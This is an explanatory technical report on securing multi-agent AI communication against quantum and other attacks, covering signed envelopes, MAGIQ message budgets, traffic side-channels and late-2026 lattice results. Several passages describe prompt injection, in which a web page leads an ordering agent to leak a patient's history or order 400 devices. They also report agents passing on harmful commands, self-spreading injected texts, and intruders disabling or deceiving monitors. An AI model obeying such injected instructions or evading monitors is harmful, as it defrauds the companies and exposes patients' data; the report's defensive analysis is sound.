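4. The shops' agent puts the order in a signed envelope, and the platform passes the envelope on.
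5. The manufacturer's agent checks the envelope's signature and the credential before it acts on the order.
6. Monitoring software gives each agent a trust score. If the score falls below a minimum, a program on the ledger revokes the agent's credentials.

The envelope is necessary because TLS protects only one connection at a time. The platform's agent decrypts the order from the shops and encrypts it again for the manufacturer. In between, it could change 40 devices to 400, but the shops' signature would reveal the change. The platform could still read the order, delay it or drop it. Encrypting the envelope's contents for the manufacturer would also hide the prices from the platform.

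Budzyn and colleagues use the compact binary format CBOR for the envelope, with COSE, a standard for signing CBOR data. If the platform's software reads an order in JSON and writes it out again, it may rearrange the fields, and the signature would then no longer match even though the meaning is the same. CBOR has rules that avoid this by always producing the same bytes from the same data. The envelope grows if every agent along the way adds to it. Five ML-DSA-65 signatures, for example, would take up 16.5 KB.

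In *MCPS*, Sharif proposes adding signed envelopes, replay protection and signed tool descriptions to MCP. Clients and servers that do not support the extension can still work as before, so the manufacturer would have to refuse unsigned orders to benefit fully. Otherwise, an attacker could send an unsigned order.

Login credentials can also end up in messages that pass through several agents. Ghumare warns that every agent in the chain can read them. A2A recommends sending credentials over a separate secure channel, or using ones that only the requesting agent can read and use.

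Budzyn and colleagues propose storing ML-KEM keys on the ledger so that agents can connect using KEMTLS-PDK. This makes the ledger the root of trust for these keys, as they write in one place, although they write elsewhere that it is not the root of trust. Someone who can replace the manufacturer's key on the ledger can impersonate the manufacturer, so ledger entries need post-quantum signatures too. Before using a stored key, the shops' agent must check that it is still valid, and an online check could take up some of the time that KEMTLS-PDK saves.

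Revocation also takes time. An agent could open new connections until the ledger confirms that its credentials are invalid. Its SPIFFE certificate would also remain usable until it expires, unless the other side checks the ledger during the handshake.

The design includes an optional zero-knowledge proof that an order follows an agreed policy, such as a permitted format. A malicious order that meets the policy would still pass. Many of the fastest proof systems rely on elliptic curves, so Budzyn and colleagues suggest hash-based proofs instead. They expect that generating proofs could cause unacceptable delays.

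They did not build or measure any of this. Their abstract says that the paper evaluates KEMTLS, but the evaluation is a discussion without experiments, and they describe the work as "primarily theoretical". Many of the parts exist separately:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Hybrid key exchange in TLS 1.3 | Internet standards document published in July 2026 |
| Short-lived SPIFFE certificates | Existing software; not tested with this design |
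| COSE signatures | Specification published in 2022; cost for agent messages not measured |
| KEMTLS-PDK with keys from the ledger | Proposed; KEM authentication for TLS still in standardization |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of policy | Proposed and optional |
| Trust scores with automatic revocation | Proposed |

The shops could adopt the first three parts without a ledger, because they already know the manufacturer and could exchange public keys with it when they sign their supply contract. A ledger would be more useful in a market where agents often deal with unfamiliar companies.

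### QSC and CA-MCPQ

In *Quantum-Secure-by-Construction (QSC)*, Bishwas, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built and tested. Most of them work at the consulting firm PwC. An orchestrator divides a user's request into tasks, agents carry them out, and the orchestrator combines the results. Every message has authenticated encryption, an ML-DSA-65 signature and a random nonce. The receiver rejects any message whose nonce it has seen before.

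QSC combines up to three sources for each encryption key: an ML-KEM secret, numbers from a quantum random number generator, and a key from quantum key distribution (QKD). In QKD, one side sends single particles of light to the other, and an eavesdropper who measures them causes errors that both sides can detect. QKD's security does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, but the two sides need special equipment and a fibre or satellite link. They must also authenticate their ordinary messages by other means, or an attacker could pose as each side to the other.

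QKD slows with distance. Bishwas and colleagues cite a record of 115.8 megabits of key per second over 10 km, and 111.7 kilobits per second over 202 km. A software component called the policy agent chooses the protection for each link by weighing security against delay and cost, subject to local law. Where there is no QKD link, it uses ML-KEM, either alone or with quantum random numbers. The shops and their manufacturer would almost certainly have no QKD link.

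The design is inconsistent about how QKD contributes to the key. The formula for the key joins the QKD and ML-KEM secrets, so an attacker would have to learn both. But the published pseudocode for running a task uses the QKD key alone when one is available. An error in the QKD equipment could then expose the messages even if ML-KEM is secure.

On a laptop with an Apple M3 Pro processor, signing with ML-DSA-65 took 0.34 milliseconds and verifying took 0.08 milliseconds. Generating a random nonce with the quantum device took 1.157 milliseconds, longer than signing and verifying combined. An operating system's random number generator would be faster and is considered secure when properly seeded. QSC would still detect replayed messages with that generator, because the receiver detects them by storing old nonces.

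Bishwas and colleagues also deployed the system on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a small gateway beside each component handles post-quantum TLS. This is a practical way to upgrade existing agents because their code stays the same. However, it does not protect messages between an agent and its gateway. The table compares the published figures for the seven connections, in milliseconds.

| Connection | Laptop | Azure | Difference |
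|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 1.06 | 326.00 | 324.94 |
| Handshake with an agent | 0.41 | 297.41 | 297.00 |
| Publishing a task | 2.26 | 299.26 | 297.00 |
| Fetching a task | 1.10 | 298.10 | 297.00 |
| Returning a result | 3.38 | 300.38 | 297.00 |
| Shared memory | 4.53 | 301.53 | 297.00 |
| Combining the results | 9.83 | 306.83 | 297.00 |

For six of the seven connections, the Azure figure is exactly 297 milliseconds more than the laptop figure. Independent measurements would not differ by the same amount to a hundredth of a millisecond, so these six Azure figures look like the laptop figures with a fixed network delay added. They still make it plausible that network delay is much longer than the time the cryptography takes, but they don't confirm it in a real deployment.

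Both tests simulated QKD. Bishwas and colleagues assumed that establishing a new 128-bit key takes 10 milliseconds, but the laptop times for all five connections with QKD are shorter than that, so they must exclude the time to establish a key. Combining the results was the slowest step because the orchestrator checks the agents' signatures one at a time, though it could check them in parallel.

In another simulation, QSC rejected all 50,000 altered messages and all 50,000 replayed ones. This helps catch programming errors, but any correct signature software would reject random alterations. The test did not include an attacker with a stolen key or a legitimate agent acting on false instructions. Bishwas and colleagues list the security properties they expect but do not prove them formally.

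Yoon, Kim and Seo (2025) extend MCP in *CA-MCPQ*. They require both sides to use post-quantum authentication, derive the encryption keys from a KEM and number the messages to prevent replay attacks. Their protocol avoids bearer tokens because these can be stolen. They report that the overhead is negligible compared with running the model.

In CA-MCPQ, an AI model judges from the context how much security a conversation needs, and the two sides then agree on suitable algorithms. An attacker might be able to weaken the protection by adding text to the context that makes an order look unimportant. Even the strongest lattice schemes take only a fraction of a millisecond, so shops could avoid this risk by setting a fixed minimum level of security.

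### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Encryption with AES-GCM hides the contents of a message but not its length, and post-quantum encryption does not change this. Chatbots often send each token, a word or part of a word, as soon as the model generates it. An eavesdropper can then work out the length of each token, such as eight letters for "moderate" or four for "mild".

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn, Amit and Mirsky used token lengths to reconstruct 29% of the answers from AI assistants and infer the topic of 55%. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or used packet sizes and timing to recognize a chosen topic without reconstructing any text. Their attack only requires observing the connection, which an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can do.

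The researchers collected answers to 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups by their encrypted traffic. They tested 28 models from major providers, and many of the classifiers scored above 98%. A score of 100% would mean that the classifier ranked every conversation on the topic above every unrelated one. Google's and Amazon's models were more resistant, possibly because they send several tokens at a time.

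McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. For many models, they could set the classifier to catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations without raising any false alarms. But 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to establish such a low false-alarm rate. Even if all of them had been used as test cases and none had raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 per 10,000 conversations. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms and at most 0.2 correct ones, so most alarms would be false.

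They tested three countermeasures, each of which weakened the attack without stopping it completely:

- Random padding adds text of varying length to each packet. It uses more data and does not hide the timing.
- Batching sends several tokens together. At 100 tokens per second, batches of five delay the first word by 40 milliseconds.
- Packet injection adds dummy packets at random times. One dummy for every real packet doubles the number of packets.

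OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections after the researchers reported the attack. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure add random text to a separate field of each streamed message. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to matter in practice.

Agents can reveal more than chatbots because each task produces a pattern of model calls and tool use. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to identify which agent a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 would mean no missed or false identifications). Their system's top three guesses about real users' personal attributes included the correct answer 69.1% of the time.

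The shops can hide orders more easily than streamed answers. Their agent could use TLS 1.3's padding to make every order 4 KB, and send orders at fixed times. At 1,000 orders a day, this would take about 4 MB. An observer would still see that the two companies are in contact, and could count the orders unless the agent also sent dummy ones.

### Where the monitor can read messages

The shops have reasons to read their own agent's messages. In the earlier example, a supplier's page got the agent to include Mrs Hall's hearing history in an order. A filter between the agent and the internet could stop the order only if the filter could read it. If the agent encrypts the order directly for the manufacturer, the filter receives random-looking data. According to A2A, its agents do not show one another their memory or tools, so the manufacturer can't check how the history got into the order either.

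The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes monitoring at a gateway easier. Its *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes how operators can send requests to any of several servers through a simple load balancer. The client copies the name of the requested tool and, if the operator chooses, selected parameters into headers, so a gateway can inspect them without reading the whole message. The gateway must decrypt the TLS connection to read the headers, so an intruder who takes over the gateway can read entire messages.

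Model Context Protocol requires servers that process a message to check that its headers match it. Otherwise, an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message. Operators should keep patients' names and similar details out of these headers, because gateways often log headers.

Budzyn and colleagues put the monitor on the machines that run the agents. They give the example of AgentSight, a research tool that reads an agent's exchanges with its model and links them to the files, programs and network connections the agent then uses. It could show that the agent read Mrs Hall's notes shortly after opening the supplier's page. AgentSight runs partly in the Linux kernel, outside the agent's own program, but an intruder who controls the whole machine could still switch the monitor off or give it false data.

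An attacker could also use false data to lower the trust score of the manufacturer's agent. If the agent looks slow or unreliable, the automatic revocation in step 6 could disconnect it from all its customers.

In QSC, the orchestrator decrypts every agent's result and records it in a signed log. The task server and shared memory handle only encrypted data, so an intruder there learns little from the messages. The orchestrator is therefore the natural place for a monitor and the most valuable target for an attacker.

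The simplest arrangement for the shops is to check each order on their own machine before the agent encrypts it. The check should run as a separate program that holds the signing key, so the agent cannot send a valid order without passing the check. The program's logs would contain the same health information as the agent's notes and would need the same protection.

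## Signed permissions and message budgets in MAGIQ

A filter on the shops' side can stop a bad order before it leaves, but the manufacturer also has to protect itself. Mutual TLS gives it a private connection to an agent with a valid certificate. The certificate does not show whether the shops want that agent to place orders, or how many messages it may send. If the agent sends 10,000 enquiries overnight, the manufacturer pays for a model to read each one and needs to know which company is responsible.

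### One-time keys and access tokens in SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, present a system that lets owners control who may contact their agents. A central service, the provider, keeps a register of users and agents. A user is the person or company that owns an agent. The manufacturer, for example, would give the provider a contact policy under which any ordering agent from the shops may make contact ten times. It would also upload a stock of one-time public keys, while its agent keeps the matching private keys. Contact then works as follows:

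1. The shops' agent asks the provider for access. The provider checks the manufacturer's policy and hands over one of the one-time keys.
2. The two agents combine this key with the shops' agent's own long-term key to compute a shared secret.
3. The manufacturer's agent uses the secret to encrypt an access token. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the shops' agent's public key.
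4. The shops' agent attaches the token to every request. Once the token expires or runs out, the agent has to go back to the provider.

Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of misbehaving agent. SAGA stopped seven, including agents with expired tokens, agents with tokens issued to someone else, and agents that tried to register copies of themselves. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA let it in until the token ran out.

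SAGA limits incoming requests for each pair of agents, so the shops cannot cap the total number of messages their agent sends to several suppliers for one task. It also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, so an attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate an agent's private keys and impersonate the agent.

### How a MAGIQ session works

Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIQ*, published a successor in May 2026 that keeps the provider and uses post-quantum cryptography throughout. Two of them also worked on SAGA. The owner of an agent sets four limits:

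- which agents it may contact, and which may contact it
- how many sessions it may have with each of them
- how many messages it may send in a session
- how long it may stay active

The provider enforces the first two limits, and the agent at the other end checks the last two. A session belongs to a task and can continue over several TLS connections.

Suppose the shops allow their agent 20 sessions with the manufacturer's agent, and the manufacturer allows 10. The provider applies the lower number. Both companies and their agents have already registered and generated XMSS keys, the hash-based kind that can sign only a limited number of times. A session then has five steps:

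1. The shops' agent asks the provider for the manufacturer's agent. The provider checks both contact lists, subtracts one from the remaining sessions, and returns the address, the keys and a signed authorisation that names both agents.
2. The shops' agent prepares a hash chain, which works like a strip of numbered tickets, one for each message it may send. Signing software under the shops' control signs the end of the chain and its length.
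3. The agent sends the authorisation, the signed chain end, the first ticket, a time limit and a random number. It signs this opening message with its own XMSS key.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks everything and replies with a signed chain of its own and a second random number. Both agents hash the two random numbers to get a session key.
5. Every later message carries the sender's next ticket and an HMAC tag made with the session key. The session ends when the task is finished or when either agent runs out of tickets or time.

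### Three messages and no fourth

Leslie Lamport proposed hash chains in 1981 for checking passwords. MAGIQ takes the idea from payment schemes of the 1990s, in which a customer paid tiny amounts by revealing one hash after another. The principle works with any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. As a toy version, take a number, square it and keep the last three digits. (This function is easy to reverse, unlike SHA-256.)

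The shops' agent starts from the secret number 137. Its square is 18,769, which leaves 769. The square of 769 is 591,361, which leaves 361, and the square of 361 is 130,321, which leaves 321. The shops' software signs the number 321 together with the length 3. The agent then spends the chain backwards:

| Message | Ticket | Check by the manufacturer's agent | Tickets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opens the session) | 361 | 361² ends in 321 | 2 |
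| 2 | 769 | 769² ends in 361 | 1 |
| 3 | 137 | 137² ends in 769 | 0 |
| 4 | none | needs a number whose square ends in 137 | rejected |

No square ends in 7, so there is no fourth ticket. With SHA-256, a suitable input might exist, but nobody could find it. The manufacturer's agent would reject the message anyway, because the shops signed a length of 3 and its counter has reached zero. The shops' agent cannot change that length without a new signature from the shops.

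MAGIQ also hashes the position in the chain, the session number and the other agent's name into every step. A corrupted agent therefore cannot reuse the same tickets with a second supplier or in another session. A ticket is 32 bytes and can be checked with one hash, whereas signing every message with XMSS would add 2,692 bytes to each.

### Sharing one budget among several suppliers

Suppose the shops want quotes from four suppliers and allow their agent 20 messages in total. The agent prepares four chains of five tickets, one for each supplier, because each supplier sees only its own messages and could not tell which tickets from a single shared chain had already been used elsewhere. The shops' software puts the four chain ends in a Merkle tree and signs the root once. Each supplier receives the signed root and a proof of two hashes (64 bytes) that its chain belongs to the tree.

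This requires the agent to know all four suppliers in advance. If it chooses the next supplier after hearing from the last one, the shops sign a tree of four one-time public keys and give the agent the private keys. Each time the agent picks a supplier, it signs a new chain with one of these keys.

In the flexible version, a corrupted agent could use one of its four keys to sign chains for ten different suppliers. Each supplier would see a valid proof and accept five messages, so the agent could send 50 messages with a key meant to cover only five of its 20-message budget. Avizheh and colleagues assume that secure record-keeping prevents such reuse, but a corrupted agent holds the keys and has no reason to keep honest records. Only the provider's limit on sessions would restrain it.

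### What the proof establishes

The security proof uses universal composability, a framework that Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. It compares the real world, where agents run MAGIQ, with an ideal world, where they hand their messages to an incorruptible referee who delivers them, counts them and stops the session at the limit. An observer sets the tasks, sees the results of the honest parties and works with the attacker. MAGIQ is secure if, for every attack in the real world, a simulated attack in the ideal world looks the same to the observer.

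The observer would notice if the manufacturer's agent accepted a fourth message in the real world, because the referee would have stopped that message. The observer can also run any other protocols at the same time, so the guarantee still holds when MAGIQ is part of a larger system.

The theorem covers registration, authorisation, sessions between two agents, and sessions with several agents under a fixed plan. It says that outsiders cannot read, change, replay or reorder messages, and that agents cannot exceed their limits. This depends on several assumptions:

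| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The users are honest | An owner can sign whatever budget it likes for its own agent |
| The certificate authority is honest | An attacker can obtain a certificate in the shops' name |
| The provider follows the protocol | It can authorise agents that the contact lists exclude |
| Attackers corrupt agents only beforehand | The proof does not cover an agent whose software an intruder takes over during a session |
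| At least one agent in the session is honest | Two corrupted agents can ignore every message and time limit |
| All clocks agree with a trusted one | A session can continue after its time is up |
| Trusted hardware protects the users' signing software | An intruder can sign new chains and give an agent an unlimited budget |

The theorem also assumes unforgeable signatures, a secure TLS channel and hash functions that behave like random functions. The published version outlines the arguments but leaves the detailed comparison of the two worlds and the proof for flexible plans to a longer paper, and it does not model suppliers that contact further agents to answer a request. The attacker in the proof has a quantum computer but can query the idealised hash function on only one ordinary input at a time. A real quantum attacker can evaluate SHA-256 on many inputs in superposition, so a complete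 proof would have to allow for that.

The XMSS signatures rely only on hash functions, but the session also relies on ML-DSA, a lattice scheme, because both random numbers travel through a TLS connection whose certificates use it. An attacker who could forge those certificates could sit between the two agents, read both numbers and compute the session key. They could then change 40 devices to 400, compute a new HMAC tag and pass on the genuine ticket.

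### A provider that breaks the rules

The provider is a tempting target because it decides who may contact whom. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what an intruder could do after taking over SAGA's provider. The intruder could register accounts without checking that a real person stands behind them, which makes the accounts' agents untraceable. They could also falsely confirm that they had deactivated an agent, or let agents contact companies that had excluded them. MAGIQ's provider performs the same checks, so it has the same weaknesses.

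Laws and colleagues built three main remedies for SAGA:

- Several machines can run the provider together and vote on every decision. Four machines tolerate one corrupted machine, but throughput falls to about 1% of SAGA's.
- Monitoring software can compare the requests that reach the provider with the changes in its database. This keeps about 95% of the throughput.
- Users can send test requests with known correct answers, such as an attempt to contact an agent that should refuse them. This keeps about 85%.

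Tests expose a dishonest provider sooner if it cheats more often. Suppose users run four tests every 15 seconds and the provider cheats on one request in ten. Each round has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of catching it, so detection takes 44 seconds on average. If it cheats on one request in 1,000, detection takes about an hour. These figures assume that the provider cannot tell tests from ordinary requests. A provider that cheated only the shops would pass everyone else's tests, so the shops would have to run their own. None of the three remedies stops an intruder from reading the provider's data.

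### Time and data beside SAGA

| Step | MAGIQ | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| User registration, on the user's computer | 36.2 s | 2.34 ms |
| Agent registration, on the user's computer | 36.0 s | 15.09 ms |
| User registration, at the provider | 0.26 ms | 194.09 ms |
| Agent registration, at the provider | 5.4 ms | 212.85 ms |
| Authorisation, at the provider | 2.96 ms | 1.46 ms |
| Authorisation, initiating agent | 4.10 ms | part of the handshake |
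| Handshake, initiating agent | 4.01 ms | 3.17 ms |
| Handshake, user's signing software | 1.55 ms | none |
| Handshake, responding agent | 4.71 ms | 1.83 ms |
| Each message, initiating agent | 0.03 ms | 1.44 ms |
| Each message, responding agent | 0.03 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Data to open a session | 88.65 KB | 2.12 KB |
| Data per request | 0.56 KB | 0.59 KB |

The 36 seconds are spent computing the XMSS key tree, and each user and agent needs its own. Every step of a session takes less than 5 milliseconds. The comparison with SAGA is inexact because SAGA's figures probably come from its own 2025 paper, which they match to a hundredth of a millisecond, and therefore from a different computer. SAGA's registration times also include issuing certificates and updating the registers. MAGIQ's messages take little computation because a ticket and an HMAC tag need only a few hashes, but some of the gap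 between 0.03 and 1.44 milliseconds may be due to the hardware.

Opening a session in MAGIQ takes about 42 times as much data as in SAGA, mostly because of post-quantum certificates and signatures. Over a session of ten requests, that averages 9.4 KB per request, compared with 0.8 KB for SAGA. The shops would hardly notice the difference on an office connection.

Avizheh and colleagues estimate the total delay for a task with a formula:

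overhead = (round trip to the provider + cryptography) × number of sessions

The number of sessions is the number of requests divided by the budget per session, rounded up. The cryptography takes 20.33 milliseconds in the paper's calculation, although the five session steps in its table add up to only 17.33 milliseconds. With agents in Europe and Asia and the provider on the US west coast, one session takes 0.176 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for SAGA. The round trip must therefore account for about 156 milliseconds of the MAGIQ session.

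An agent making 100 requests with a budget of 10 per session needs 10 sessions. The overhead is 10 × 0.176 = 1.76 seconds, or 17.6 milliseconds per request. With a budget of 50, it needs two sessions, and the overhead falls to 3.5 milliseconds per request. But a misbehaving agent could then send 50 messages before the provider next checks whether it is still allowed to send them.

Avizheh and colleagues put the overhead at less than 0.8% of the model's running time in their two direct comparisons with SAGA. Their own measurements give 0.50% for one and 0.99% for the other, and more for newer, faster models:

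| Model | Calendar task | Email task | Writing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.50% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 0.99% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.41% | 1.26% | 0.58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.55% | 1.99% | 1.69% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 2.42% | 2.41% | 1.65% |

The overhead stays at 0.176 seconds while the models get faster, so its share of the total time will continue to grow. Even 2.4% is a small delay for most tasks, and moving the provider closer would reduce the overhead more than faster cryptography could.

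### One-time keys that run out or repeat

An XMSS key with the settings that Avizheh and colleagues chose can sign 65,536 times. An agent signs once for each session it opens, so one that opens a session every minute would use up its key in about 45 days. The provider signs every authorisation, so if it used the same settings and served 100 such agents, its key would last less than 11 hours. Larger XMSS trees allow more signatures but take longer to generate.

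Restored backups are a more serious problem, because they can make an agent reuse one-time keys. Wiggers (2026) warns that reuse allows forgeries in *Hash-based Signatures*, draft guidance for the IETF. An attacker might then be able to forge an opening message from the shops' agent. Restoring the shops' signing software from a backup would be worse, because an attacker might be able to forge budgets. MAGIQ assumes that honest parties protect their records, and operators of cloud servers would have to exclude these keys from ordinary backups.

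A deliberate clone gains less because it has the same name and keys as the original. The provider therefore counts their sessions together, and two copies in one session share the same tickets.

The proof works with any unforgeable signature scheme, so the shops and the provider could use ML-DSA-65 instead. Each signature would grow from 2,692 to 3,309 bytes, but registration would take a fraction of a second, the keys would not run out and nobody would have to keep a count. MAGIQ's TLS connections already depend on ML-DSA, so the change would add little new risk.

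### Harmful requests within the limits

A message budget does not restrict what the messages contain. An agent with three tickets can use its second message to order 400 devices for delivery to a stranger. Lower budgets help against floods of messages, but Budzyn and colleagues warn that a budget that is too low can disrupt legitimate work.

The sender may not be malicious. Suppose the shops' agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to order 400 devices for a new warehouse. If the agent obeys, it requests an authorisation, opens a session and sends the order with a valid ticket and tag. Every check at the manufacturer succeeds, so the manufacturer ships the devices. The agent still counts as honest in MAGIQ's formal model because it ran its own program and kept its keys secret, and the theorem still holds.

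The receiving agent's model may be more likely to carry out a harmful request from another agent than one from a person. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models the same harmful command in three ways. Seventeen carried it out when it came directly from a user, and 15 when it was in a document they retrieved. All 18 carried it out when another agent passed it on, including models that had refused it before. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. A valid signature could make models even more likely to comply if developers present signed messages to them as trustworthy.

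Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how much signing helps. They built a system of six agents that analyse financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 different texts for each. They ran every attack on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate. The table shows the average for each kind of attack:

| Defence | In user input | In tool outputs | In messages between agents | Against the coordinating agent |
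|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four together | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing made no difference to attacks that put instructions in tool outputs, which is how the web page would mislead the shops' agent. Filters that look for instructions in incoming text reduced the attack success rate from 43% to 9.5%, but they also flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. All the texts came from a fixed set, so an attacker who adapts to the filters could succeed more often.

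The fall in attack success from 31% to 2.8% for messages between agents is probably too optimistic. Paul and Nandy explain that injected text cannot forge a signature. But in one of their four attacks on these messages, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which it can sign with its own key. They also credit signing with stopping only three of the four attacks. The fourth, which floods the receiver with text until it loses track of its original instructions, succeeded 28% of the time without signing. Even if signing stopped the other three completely, the average would still be 7%, so the 2.8% is at best evidence about forged messages.

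Harmful instructions can also spread from one agent to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviews three studies of this, and the attacker didn't need access to the channels between agents in any of them. Each misled agent passed the instructions on in its ordinary messages, which MAGIQ would encrypt, count and authenticate like any others.

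*Mind Viruses* (2026) tested texts that lead an agent to save them in its files and pass them on in its next conversation. In one example, the text infected about 16% of the agents at the third step. As a rough rule, such a text spreads exponentially if each agent talks to more than 1/p others, where p is the probability of infection. At 16%, the threshold is about six agents.

MAGIQ's contact lists could help here. If each agent may contact only five others, an infected agent infects an average of 0.8 others, and the outbreak dies out. A more persuasive text with a 50% infection rate would keep spreading, because it needs only three contacts per agent. Limits on contacts therefore slow an outbreak and may stop a weak one without examining the text.

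### What the victim can prove

After shipping 400 devices to a stranger, the manufacturer knows which agent placed the order and which company owns that agent. It can remove the agent from its contact list, after which the provider will refuse any further sessions. It can also warn the shops, whose own monitoring may have missed the problem. Budzyn and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can look healthy by the usual technical measures.

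Blocking one agent may not be enough if it has already misled others. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a group of agents that still failed after a defence found and repaired the original attackers, because the agents those attackers had misled kept spreading the harmful content.

In a dispute, the manufacturer can show an outsider three signatures: the provider's authorisation, the shops' signature on the message budget, and their agent's signature on the opening message. Together they prove that the shops' agent opened a session with a certain budget, but not what it ordered, because the order has only an HMAC tag. Both agents hold the session key, so the manufacturer could have written "400" and computed the tag itself.

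The tickets do not settle the matter either. At the end of a chain, the receiving agent recomputes the secret starting number as a final check. The published formula derives that number from the session number, the two agents' names and a counter, all of which both agents know. If the formula uses no other secret, the manufacturer could calculate every ticket itself.

Avizheh and colleagues say that anyone can verify who sent a message, but this message format allows that only for the opening message. The shops' agent could make its orders verifiable too by signing each one, as in the signed envelopes that Budzyn and colleagues propose. With ML-DSA-65, that would add 3,309 bytes and about a tenth of a millisecond to each order.

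A signed order would still identify the shops but not the author of the web page. To find the page, the shops would need a record of what their agent had read, such as the links that MemLineage keeps between memory entries. The supply contract could specify who pays for an order from a misled agent, or require an employee to approve any order for more than 100 devices.

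## The code-breaking results of November and December 2026

Almost every public-key scheme described so far relies on structured lattices, RSA or elliptic curves. Two findings by AI companies, made public in late 2026, affect how long these schemes may last. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On December 2, US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, without naming it. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) could not yet tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

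### A quantum attack on structured lattices

Anthropic produced the papers with unreleased Claude models while testing their capabilities. Otto reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. Several of the cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities and companies. CIRG gave its verdict in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

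Outside review matters because lattice attacks often turn out to be wrong. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes an attack that would have been even faster than Anthropic's. In August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that Simon's algorithm cannot work. CIRG raised no such objection to Anthropic's algorithm.

The new attack exploits the regularity that keeps ML-KEM's keys small. Multiplying one of ML-KEM's polynomials by X only rotates the coefficients and reverses one sign. With four coefficients, (1, 2, 0, 5) becomes (−5, 1, 2, 0). A structured lattice that contains the first list also contains the second. Attackers search for lattice points unusually close to the origin, and the two lists are equally close, so finding one such point gives them several more without further searching. Ryan explains that the most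 practical attacks ignore this structure and treat the lattice like any other.

CIRG gives the running time of Anthropic's algorithm as n^(poly(k)·log n), leaving out smaller factors. In this formula, n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, k is the number of polynomials the scheme combines, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k, such as k² or k³. If k stays fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial in n, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential function.

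The table compares three invented running times that all start at 2⁶⁴ steps. Logarithms are to base 2.

| n | Polynomial: n⁸ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log n) | Exponential: 2^(n/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁸⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2⁹⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2¹²⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ |

Cryptographers had assumed that structured lattices behave as in the last column, so that a modest increase in n would defeat any attacker. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that these lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers in the theoretical sense.

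### Why the formula is not a cost estimate

The first row of the table does not show that an attacker could break ML-KEM in 2⁶⁴ steps, because the formula gives only how the time grows and leaves out a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor is 16, the time at n = 256 is 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, and the formula is still true.

CIRG therefore estimated directly how many quantum operations the attack needs, with help from AI models, which it also used to improve the attack. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the estimate is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. ML-KEM-512 is meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2¹²⁸ keys, so the older attacks need much less computation than the new one, and they are already out of reach. Ferry (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA*, adds that a single step of the new attack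 needs about 2⁸⁴⁰ copies of a quantum state, compared with roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The way NIST scaled its standards also helps against the attack. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024. With n fixed, the formula becomes exponential in poly(k), so the attack loses its advantage. FN-DSA, the lattice signature scheme still in development, raises n instead, from 512 to 1,024. By the formula alone, this increases the exponent of the attack's running time only from 81 to 100, whereas the exponent for older attacks roughly doubles. The larger version of FN-DSA therefore gains less from its size than its designers intended, though this doesn't make the scheme breakable.

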